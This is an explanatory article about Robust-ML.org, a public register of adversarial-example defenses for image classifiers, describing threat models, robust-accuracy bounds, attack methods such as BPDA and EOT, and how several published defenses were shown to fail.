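# Robust-ML.org: a public register of adversarial-example defenses and the attacks that broke them

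## What Robust-ML.org was and what it recorded

Robust-ML.org is a public website, launched in 2018, that lists defenses against adversarial examples in machine learning. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually only slightly, to make a model get it wrong. For example, the pixels in a photograph of a dog might be changed so little that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier labels it a truck. A defense is a model or method proposed as resistant to such inputs. For each defense, the site records the accuracy its authors claimed under attack, the limits they set on the attacker, and any independent attempts to test that claim.

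The homepage names four maintainers (Aleksander Mądry, Anish Athalye, Dimitris Tsipras and Logan Engstrom) and four advisers (Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner, Percy Liang and Zico Kolter). Mądry and Tsipras had co-written one of the defenses on the list and Kolter another, while Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent the preceding months breaking defenses. Work on the project had begun by April 2018, the date of the last change to its example code. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner presented *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* at the machine-learning conference ICML that July and directed the audience to the site to "track progress".

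Progress was hard to track because the claim for a defense and its refutation usually appeared in different papers, so a reader of the first could easily miss the second. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye, Mądry, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, says other researchers soon showed that most proposed defenses had been tested incorrectly or incompletely. It recommends that if one paper claims 99% accuracy under attack and a later one lowers the figure to 80%, everyone afterwards should quote 80%, and it names Robust-ML.org as a site built to help with this. It also estimates that only one paper re-evaluates existing defenses for every ten that propose new ones.

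### The terms of a claim

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and how far the attacker may change the input. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could refute it by replacing a picture of a dog with a real picture of a truck.

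Most research on images limits the attacker to a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Carlini gives the example of MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits where 0.0 is black and 1.0 is white. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attacker can brighten a black pixel to 0.3 or darken a white one to 0.7, and can do this to every pixel at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, so it combines changes across the whole picture. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels differ. Budgets have a natural ceiling because, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess.

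A white-box attacker knows the model and the defense completely. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, called Kerckhoffs' principle, because a system that depends on a secret design fails when the design leaks. The defender may still keep something small and replaceable secret, as a cryptographer does with a key. For example, a defense may draw fresh random numbers for each input and keep them secret, as long as the attacker knows their distribution.

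Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows, so an image doesn't count if even one permitted change causes an error. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a mathematical proof shows that no permitted change can alter its answer. It is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

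### Why a defense's score can only fall

On an ordinary benchmark, the test images stay the same, so anyone who runs a model on them gets the same score, and the top score only goes up. "There is no single test set for security", according to the slides from the ICML talk. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works and can gather evidence for this only by trying hard to find one and failing. Random trials are a poor substitute because an attacker searches for failures deliberately. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

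Researchers usually can't calculate a model's true robust accuracy either. Computing it exactly under norm budgets is NP-hard even for single-layer neural networks, and impractical for large ones, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, which introduced the leaderboard that later took over from the site. Researchers run attacks instead. If an attack fools the model on an image, the model is not robust on that image. A failed attack proves very little, because a better one might succeed. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

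The bound has a simple form. Take n test images and a set A of attacks, all of which respect the threat model. Let c(a, i) equal 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. Then

robust accuracy ≤ (1/n) · Σᵢ min{ c(a, i) : a ∈ A }

The minimum inside the sum means that an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack also does not count as robust, since leaving an image unchanged is within the budget. Adding an attack to A can lower the total but never raise it.

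The order of the two operations matters. Suppose that a model classifies 100 images correctly, that attack A fools it on 30 of them and attack B on 40, and that 20 images fall to both. Together the attacks fool the model on 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 images, so the bound is 50%. Computing the accuracy under each attack separately and reporting the lower one would give 60%, because it would count as robust the ten images on which only attack A succeeds.

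Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, describes an extreme case of this mistake, in which each of n attacks fools the model on only one of n images, and each on a different image. For large n, accuracy under the worst single attack is close to 100%, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image reduces it to zero. Goodfellow's remedy, attack bundling, is the calculation above expressed in error rates. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same calculation but add that in practice accuracy under the worst single attack is often very close to the combined figure, so the ten-point gap in the example above is probably wider than most.

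A proof gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. One listed defense, by Croce and colleagues, has an accuracy of 96.42% on MNIST under the attacks they tried and a certified accuracy of 96.37%, both for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. If the proof is correct, the model's true robust accuracy on those test images lies between the two, and no future attack within that budget can push it below 96.37%. The gap is far wider for most models, because certification methods tend to underestimate robustness badly unless the designers trained the model with the proof in mind. The guarantee covers only the images that someone has checked.

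### What an entry holds

The main table on Robust ML has seven columns. "Defense" gives the paper's title and authors with a link to the code, "Venue" the conference that published it, and "Dataset" the images used to test the defense. "Threat Model" gives the norm and the budget. "Natural Accuracy" gives the accuracy without an attack, and "Claims" gives the accuracy the authors say remains under one. "Analyses" lists third-party security evaluations, which a plain bibliography would not include. The project's repository page, Robust ML's *Adversarial Example Defenses*, describes the site as a catalog of defenses "paired with attacks that break them (where applicable)".

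One row covers *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Tsipras and three others, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training. The dataset is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and the threat model is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Computers commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight steps. Natural accuracy is 87%, and the claimed accuracy under attack is 46%. That claim is an upper bound, so the attacked model misclassifies at least 54% of the test images.

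The Mądry entry has the lowest claim of the three defenses in the table with the same dataset, norm and budget. The other two are thermometer encoding, with a claim of 79%, and PixelDefend, with 70%. Yet Athalye and colleagues, who attacked defenses from the same 2018 conference, reported that they could not break the Mądry defense. A high number in the Claims column may reflect a strong defense or a weak test, and only a further attack can show which.

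To enter the table, a defense had to be published, claim white-box security, and have open code. The white-box condition excluded defenses that work only as long as nobody knows about them. It also made the claims more general, since a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not vice versa. Open code spared evaluators from having to re-implement the defenses. Carlini and colleagues recall that re-implementing the 2018 defenses for the obfuscated-gradients paper took five times as long as evaluating their security. Analyses also had to come with open code. Robust ML offered a small Python package, robustml, for stating claims in executable form. Defense authors could use it to specify a model and its threat model precisely, and others could write attacks against them.

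The threat-model column records only one part of a threat model, the attacker's capability. The admission rule covers the attacker's knowledge, and the column omits the attacker's goal, such as whether the attack must produce one particular wrong label or any wrong label. Every entry on the site uses a norm budget on images. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to keep every pixel within eight steps of the original. They defend the practice on the grounds that the limits are exact and that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

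### How far the claims can be compared

The site let authors state their claims in their own terms, so entries were faithful to the papers but often impossible to rank. The four ImageNet defenses in the main table (Prakash et al., Liao et al., Xie et al. and Guo et al.) are an example. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and undefended models make many mistakes on it.

| Defense | Threat model | Natural accuracy | Claim |
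|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deflection (Prakash) | ℓ2, ε = 0.05 | 98.9% of images the underlying model already got right | 81% of images originally classified correctly |
| Guided denoiser (Liao) | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 75% | 75% |
| Randomization (Xie) | ℓ∞, ε = 10/255 | 99.2% of images the underlying model already got right | 86% of images originally classified correctly |
| Input transformations (Guo) | ℓ2, ε = 0.06 | 75% | 70%, at an average perturbation of 0.06 |

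Xie's 86%, the highest of the four claims, counts only images that the underlying model classified correctly before any attack. If that model classified 75 of 100 photographs correctly, 86% of those would be about 65, fewer than the 75 for the denoiser or the 70 for the input transformations. Even these figures are not directly comparable, because the budgets differ. Guo's 0.06 is the average size of the perturbation, so some images may have changed by more than that, whereas a budget usually caps the change to each image.

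The oldest entry, a 2016 paper on a technique called distillation, reports how often attacks succeed rather than accuracy under attack, so a lower number is better. It claims that an attacker allowed to alter 112 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit changes the classifier's prediction only 0.45% of the time.

Some claims are upper bounds from attacks, some are certified lower bounds, and a few rows give both. Mixing the two can mislead, but it can also settle a comparison that attacks alone would leave open. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted decision trees have a certified accuracy of 76.83%, while the neural network of Croce and colleagues reaches 73.4% under attack. The trees' lower bound is above the network's upper bound, so no new attack could reverse their order. However, the 73.4% covers only the first 1,000 test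 images, and the trees' row lists no such restriction, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Ten of the seventeen rows in the main table have a combination of dataset, norm and budget that no other row shares. For those defenses, the site could record whether a claim had held up, but it could not show whether the defense was stronger than another.

### Size and last activity

The list was always small, with seventeen rows from fourteen papers: one from 2016, ten from 2018 and three from 2019. Six of the fourteen appeared at ICLR 2018, which had thirteen defense papers according to Athalye and colleagues. A separate page lists defenses that had not yet been published at a conference. It has five rows from four preprints, in the same format but without the Venue column. Across both pages, five defenses, including the Mądry entry, share that entry's threat model on CIFAR-10, and their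 claims range from 32.32% to 88.41%.

Anyone could propose an entry or an analysis by opening an issue or submitting a change on GitHub, which hosts the site's files. The project called itself community-run, though GitHub lists only three contributors to the website's 98 recorded changes. The newest defense in the main table comes from the NeurIPS conference of December 2019. Papers led by Croce and by Andriushchenko account for five of the six rows from that year, and by 2020 both researchers were building RobustBench. Robust ML's GitHub account lists the last update to the robustml package as May 30, 2019, and the last update to the website's repository as October 13, 2024.

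## How a listed defense was shown to fail

An attack breaks a defense when it stays within the threat model that the defense's authors chose and pushes accuracy well below their claim. Suppose the authors claim accuracy α under norm p with budget ε. For each test image x, the attacker must then look for an altered image x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

and the share of images that the model still gets right must fall well below α. Athalye and colleagues kept to this rule in their study of the 2018 defenses. An attacker who ignores the threat model can often find adversarial examples that look no different from the originals, but only an attack inside it proves the authors' claim wrong.

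The rule matters most when the attacker and the defender use different norms. Robust ML lists a defense by Schott and colleagues with a claim of 80% accuracy on MNIST for changes of ℓ2 size up to 1.5. Suppose someone attacks it under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and changes all 784 pixels by the full amount. The ℓ2 size of that change is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, more than five times the claimed limit. Even if the attack fooled the model on every digit, the 80% claim would stand. The result would be worth publishing because it would show users that the model's robustness does not carry over to another kind of change, but it would not count as a break. To stay within the ℓ2 limit while changing every pixel equally, the attacker could change each one by only 1.5/28, or about 0.054.

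### Claims as code

To state a claim in the robustml package, a defense's developers supply a model object that declares the dataset and the threat model (ℓ∞ with ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, for example). Its classify function takes an image and returns a label. The object can also expose the network's internal values, which a white-box attacker needs. The attack is a separate object, usually written by someone else, and a function called evaluate() runs it against the model. Robust ML's stated aim was to make "specific, testable claims" easy to make.

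This arrangement puts the threat model in the defender's code, so an attacker who wants a different budget has to change it openly. The package's README does not specify whether evaluate() rejects an altered image that exceeds the budget, so anyone who relies on the function should measure the distances separately. A dispute six years later showed the value of this precaution.

### Obfuscated gradients

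Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. The attacker computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and works out how fast it would change as each pixel value rose. Those rates of change make up the gradient. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, reduces the changes to the image if they exceed the budget, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

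A defense can defeat this procedure without becoming robust. If its design makes the gradient useless, PGD moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, and measured accuracy under attack is high even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues called this obfuscated gradients. They found three forms and matched each with an attack technique.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains an operation with no useful derivative. Many such defenses clean up the image x with a preprocessing step g before passing it to an ordinary classifier f, and g changes the image only a little, so g(x) ≈ x. By the chain rule, the slope of f(g(x)) is the slope of f at g(x) multiplied by the slope of g at x. If g rounds pixel values, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the slope of f(g(x)) is too.

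Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. The attacker runs the real defense, rounding included, to see what the classifier does, but when computing the gradient pretends that g had returned its input unchanged. Since the slope of x with respect to itself is 1, the estimate becomes

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), taken at u = g(x)

If a defense rounds pixel values to one decimal place, a pixel of 0.52 reaches the classifier as 0.5. Raising the pixel to 0.521 doesn't change the rounded value, so the slope is zero and ordinary PGD doesn't move the pixel. BPDA uses the classifier's slope at 0.5 instead. If that slope is positive, the attacker raises the pixel in steps of, say, 0.01. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the fourth step has to stop at 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The classifier's input has then changed by 0.1, about three times the budget.

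The identity function is the simplest stand-in. For an operation that changes its input a lot, the attacker can instead use any smooth function that behaves similarly. The estimated slopes are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Using the stand-in for the forward calculation as well tends to ruin the attack. Athalye and colleagues found that this failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

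Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices whenever they classify an image. A gradient computed for one random choice may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many. If t is a random transformation of the image, then

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

so the attacker can draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each and follow the mean. Against stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off some of a network's neurons, ten samples per step gave useful gradients. The defense's authors had tested it with a single step along a single sampled gradient.

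Gradients explode or vanish when a defense runs a long loop before classifying. The attacker can in principle differentiate through the loop, but the derivatives multiply at each iteration until they become enormous or negligible. Reparameterization avoids this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. If g is the loop and f is the classifier, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then adjusts z. The defended classifier's output, f(g(x)), then equals f(h(z)), whose gradient is manageable.

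Defense-GAN, a defense for MNIST, uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a digit. It replaces each input with the closest picture the generator can make. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. But the real search for the closest picture is imperfect, and it altered these images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

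### The ICLR 2018 results

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine ICLR 2018 papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of them, on local intrinsic dimensionality, described a method for detecting adversarial examples that its developers said was not meant as a defense. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues used the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 randomly chosen photographs and tried to produce a specific wrong label for each, also chosen at random. This is harder for the attacker, but they considered it a more meaningful test on ImageNet because confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman has little bearing on security.

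Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks circumvented six of them completely and Defense-GAN partially. Athalye and Carlini (2018) wrote in their conference slides that, as precautions, they had first reproduced the original claims using the original, weaker attacks, shown their findings to the defenses' authors, and published the code in case they were mistaken.

Five of the seven defenses are listed on Robust-ML.org. The middle columns of the table below compare the site's claims with those that Athalye and colleagues quoted or reproduced for the models they attacked.

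| Defense | Claim on the site | Claim in the 2018 study | Budget of the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | not listed | 50% | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 79% | 80% | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 30% |
| Randomization (Xie) | 86% | 32.8% | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations (Guo) | 70% | over 60% | normalized ℓ2, 0.01 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 51% | no figure | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 9% |
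| PixelDefend, ordinary classifier | 70% | 46% | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 9% |

Thermometer encoding appears twice because Buckman and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions in *Thermometer Encoding*, one with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and one without. The encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. The paper reported that the version with adversarial training raised the best accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 79.16%. That version's accuracy later fell to 30%, and the accuracy of the encoding alone fell to 0%. Adversarial training without the encoding does better than 30% at the same budget, so both results count against the defense.

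In the original evaluation, adversarial examples made on a different model reduced the combined version's accuracy to 67%, but the paper's own white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. This was a warning sign, because the white-box attack should have done at least as well.

The size of an attack's perturbation needs checking against each entry's budget. Athalye and colleagues summarised their result against stochastic activation pruning as 0% accuracy at ε = 0.031, but the site's entry has a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. The attack that counts against that entry is the one at 0.015, which left 9% accuracy and is still plainly a break. The attack on Guo's entry was within budget, since it used a normalized perturbation of 0.01 and the site allows an average of 0.06.

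For Xie's and Song's defenses, the two sets of claims differ so much that they probably describe different base models. Athalye and colleagues attacked Xie's randomization on a single network, InceptionV3, where Xie's own strongest attack had already cut accuracy to 32.8%. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out using EOT and cut accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. They also found that adding PixelDefend, Song's defense, to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust. That makes the site's 70% hard to believe for any version, though the 9% in the table applies only to the version without adversarial training.

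### Three more defenses

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini attacked pixel deflection and the guided denoiser, the two white-box defenses at that year's CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Pixel deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image, so they used BPDA. The guided denoiser is a neural network with ordinary gradients, so plain PGD through the whole system was enough. The attacks reduced both defenses' accuracy on ImageNet to 0% under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

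The attack on pixel deflection was probably a break in the strict sense, meaning that it stayed within the limit listed on the site. That limit is an ℓ2 distance of 0.05, whereas the attack used ℓ∞ and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. If the 0.05 is a root-mean-square average over the pixel values, the attack is well within it, since its average change cannot exceed 0.016. If it is a plain Euclidean distance, the attack is far outside it. The second reading is implausible because changing a single colour value in a whole photograph by about 13 steps out of 255 would reach the limit. Athalye and Carlini themselves describe 4/255 as stricter than the original bounds.

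For the denoiser, Liao and colleagues had said that their white-box attacks should really be called oblivious, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier but doesn't know that a denoiser protects it. Athalye and Carlini's attack did not break that narrower claim, but it did refute the entry on the site, which required white-box security. They defended their choice to assume an attacker who knows about the denoiser, arguing that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place and that many earlier schemes already withstood oblivious attacks.

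Adversarial logit pairing, on the site's separate list of preprints, failed for a more mundane reason. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a network to give similar logits, the raw scores for each class, to an image and its adversarial version. They reported the best accuracy to date under both white-box and black-box attack. Their white-box accuracy on ImageNet was 27.9% at ε = 16/255, against an attacker trying to make the network predict one particular wrong label.

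Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the defenders' evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, and accuracy dropped significantly. With their own version of PGD and up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. The training had made the loss surface bumpier near some images, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence and said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The result therefore applies to the released models, and outsiders could not test the published 27.9%.

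### What held up

Two of the nine ICLR defenses did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both kept their claims. The better known is adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues proposed it. They chose the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where y is the correct label and ℓ the loss. The inner maximum is the worst change that the budget allows, which they approximated with PGD, and the outer minimum trains the network to cope with it. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, close to the 46% on the site. Their attacks did find adversarial examples, but no more than the authors had already conceded.

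The attack used during training seems to make the difference. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training used a weaker attack, designed for its rows of ones and zeros, and the resulting network failed against a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested against a strong attack from the start, and their network's gradients remained usable. But others had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and a network trained only on ℓ∞ changes gains little protection against other kinds of change.

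Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, was the second defense to hold up, but its claimed robustness was much lower. Its accuracy was about 16% at ε = 0.015, compared with over 70% for the Mądry defense.

Athalye and colleagues left out two certified defenses from the same conference, whose claims rest on proofs rather than failed attacks. The claim for Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted decision trees also rests on a proof. Robust ML lists their certified accuracy as 87.54% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. If someone reported that an attack within that limit reduced accuracy to 80% on the same images, the proof, its implementation or the attack would have to contain an error.

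### An attack that exceeded its budget

A defense without a certificate has no proof that can be used to detect a faulty attack. In 2024, a faulty attack on one such defense went unnoticed until the defender read its code. The defense, a multi-resolution self-ensemble by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, is too recent to be on Robust-ML.org. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions from several layers of one network. In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported reducing its accuracy to almost zero with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255.

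In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the result to a bug in the attack. The attack ran PGD in rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the output of the previous round instead of the original image. Fort's replication reached 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, the total could reach 160/255, twenty times the intended limit. On December 10, 2024, Zhang agreed with this reading of the code, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later.

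The attackers then corrected their paper with three researchers who had been independently testing the same defense. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the error, thank Fort for finding it, and report new results within the budget. On CIFAR-10, the corrected attack left the defense with 11% accuracy, compared with an earlier figure of 62%. On CIFAR-100, it left 14%, compared with 48%. The earlier figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that the defense's developers had also used.

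Most of the drop came from techniques already familiar in 2018. The defense combines its layers' predictions with an operation called CrossMax, which takes the third-highest adjusted score for each class. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and tried the resulting images on the real defense. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy from 54% under ordinary PGD to 33%. EOT lowered it to 28%, and more steps, more random samples and a different loss function accounted for the rest of the drop. These figures are based on 100 test images per dataset, with ten runs for each because the defense is random, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap from the claimed accuracy is far larger.

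Only the corrected version is therefore a break. Fort maintains that the defense is still meaningfully robust, and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a properly bounded attack. That result is compatible with the 14% because Fort tested a stronger model that used all 54 layers of the network. Zhang and colleagues worked from the public training code, and noted that the larger models in the original paper had not been released.

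To guard against a repeat, Zhang and colleagues used one script to save the altered images to disk and another to test them against the original defense and data. The robustml package had separated attack from evaluation in a similar way in 2018.

Fort also questions whether every success within the budget should count as a failure of the model. At a lecture in 2024, Fort asked the audience to label two altered pictures from a short list of classes. The model now labelled one, a house, as a road and the other, a sea, as a mountain. Most people chose the model's new labels. If a change of 8/255 can alter what a person sees, the model's new answer is arguably right, even though it counts as a successful attack under the usual definition. Two pictures and a restricted list of answers are weak evidence for that, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the changes in their own altered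 images resembled the new class.

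## What authors of a defense are expected to test

The people who design a defense know it best, so they have the best chance of finding its weaknesses before they publish. Carlini and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* partly to show them how. Its core is a checklist for avoiding common mistakes, dated February 2019. The writers included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations in which following it would have revealed the flaw. They warn readers not to judge a defense by whether it satisfies the whole list, since a useless defense could satisfy every item and the Mądry defense, one of the strongest then known, does not.

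### The 2019 checklist

Developers must first state a precise threat model, because an experiment must be able to contradict a scientific claim, and "robust to adversarial examples" is too vague to test. For example, they might claim that a model keeps 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when no pixel value changes by more than 8/255. An attack that stays within that limit and lowers accuracy to 30% would refute this claim.

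Developers must then try to break the defense with an adaptive attack, one that exploits knowledge of how the defense works. The best existing attacks with their default settings aren't enough, because researchers tuned them against earlier defenses. If a standard attack fails, the developers should find out why and change it accordingly. Carlini and colleagues give almost no credit for stopping an attacker who doesn't know the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner considered such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defenses failed even against that attacker, and they now ask others not to cite the paper to justify such weak tests.

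Almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps of gradient descent can also run 1,000, so developers shouldn't stop an attack early for convenience. Doubling the number of steps is a simple check. If the longer attack finds more adversarial examples, the shorter one had not finished. The 20-step test of adversarial logit pairing would probably have failed this check.

In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues also ask for source code and trained models. An eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail, so the code is the definitive description of a defense. The released model should be the one the developers tested, which was the point in dispute over adversarial logit pairing. Carlini and colleagues also want a one-line script that runs the whole defense on an image, because outsiders need a simple and correct version more than a fast one.

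Several of the sanity checks follow from the definition of robust accuracy. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already gets it wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then

R(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε

Accuracy under attack, R(ε), can never rise as the perturbation budget ε grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can reuse any image that worked within a smaller one. It therefore can never exceed R(0), the natural accuracy. If measured accuracy rises with the budget, the attack is faulty. With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should reach zero.

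Other checks compare attacks with each other. Multi-step attacks should succeed more often than single-step attacks, and white-box attacks should succeed more often than attacks without access to the model. Thermometer encoding failed the second check in its developers' own results. Reviewers can often apply these checks to a paper's reported results without running any code.

Finally, developers should compare their defense with the accuracy that earlier defenses kept under the strongest known attack. If an earlier defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack cut it to 80%, "the original result is wrong", and a new defense with a correctly measured 85% is better. Carlini and colleagues direct readers to Robust-ML.org to find these later attacks. They also cite the site, among other evaluation resources, in their advice on releasing code.

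The guide and the site share many ideas because Athalye, Carlini, Mądry and Tsipras worked on both, so the overlap is not evidence that the site changed how other people tested their defenses.

### Thirteen defenses that followed the advice

Adaptive testing became common between 2017 and 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defenses had an adaptive evaluation in 2017, one third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They credit community efforts and guidelines in general and don't separate the effect of any one of them.

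They then attacked thirteen recent defenses and circumvented all of them. Each had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, and each illustrated a different idea. Because they selected for variety, the result isn't a failure rate for all published defenses. But they reported every defense they initially picked, so they didn't choose the cases by outcome. The developers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply to the first message.

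*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports that only three of the thirteen papers lacked an adaptive attack, while the other ten tried one that was too weak. Often the developers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering how their own defense differed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Under these attacks, most of the defenses were no more accurate than a baseline model.

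Seven of the thirteen cases illustrate the advice to attack the whole defense, or something close to it, including any step that processes the image first. Five illustrate a subtler problem with the loss, the quantity an attack tries to maximise. A higher loss should mean a stronger attack, but in many evaluations it did not. For example, if a defense rejects suspicious images, an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector. Suppose the attack gives each task a score, which is positive when it succeeds, and maximises the sum. An image that scores 5 against the classifier and −1 against the detector totals 4, but the detector catches it. An image that scores 1 against each totals only 2 but gets past both. Even a perfect search would choose the first image, whereas maximising the lower of the two scores would select the second.

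Three cases concern defenses that their developers combined with adversarial training. Many such combinations, including the one with thermometer encoding, turned out less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack used in training was too weak.

According to Carlini, the defenses were failing in basically the same way as those of 2018, by making gradient descent difficult. Carlini was most worried that the papers explicitly denied this and argued at length that their results had another cause. Yet one defense, k-winners-take-all, made gradient descent difficult on purpose. It keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient is useless.

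One reason is that developers have little to gain from a thorough test. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences seldom publish. Carlini also points to a shortage of qualified reviewers at a time when each main conference received 50 to 100 defense papers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack paper needs to show only one failure, while a defense paper has to claim that its defense survived every attack its authors tried, a claim that is harder to validate and easier for someone else to overturn.

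### Sabre

In 2024, reviewers for IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre even though its published figures broke two of the sanity rules above. Carlini (2024) pointed out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where the grey-square attack limits any model to about 10%. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Sabre's developers replied that the defense improves accuracy by removing noise from the images. Carlini answered that, in that case, leaving the image alone would be a stronger attack than any they had used.

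Carlini explains in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) that the cause was a bug in the evaluation code, which applied BPDA to a step where the attack worked better with the real gradient. Carlini changed one line to remove BPDA from that step, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The developers said their first code release had been incomplete and published a new version, which contained a rounding step that the paper had not mentioned. Operations like rounding do need BPDA, but this time the code left it out. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the defense a second time.

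Carlini sent them this attack in late March 2024. They replied that the defense needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10, but didn't send code or a description for more than six weeks, despite six emails and an appeal to the conference's program chairs. The new code arrived in late May with much wider changes, which the paper did not describe either. Carlini disabled one line of the code and broke the defense a third time.

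The developers said the paper left out the added components because they were not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini objected that the paper should have described any component the defense needs to work, and that if a component is unnecessary, the defense was already insecure. This account of the correspondence is Carlini's, but it includes the first two code changes in full, so others can check them.

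A paper accepted at the previous year's conference made an even stranger claim, that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Claims about language models

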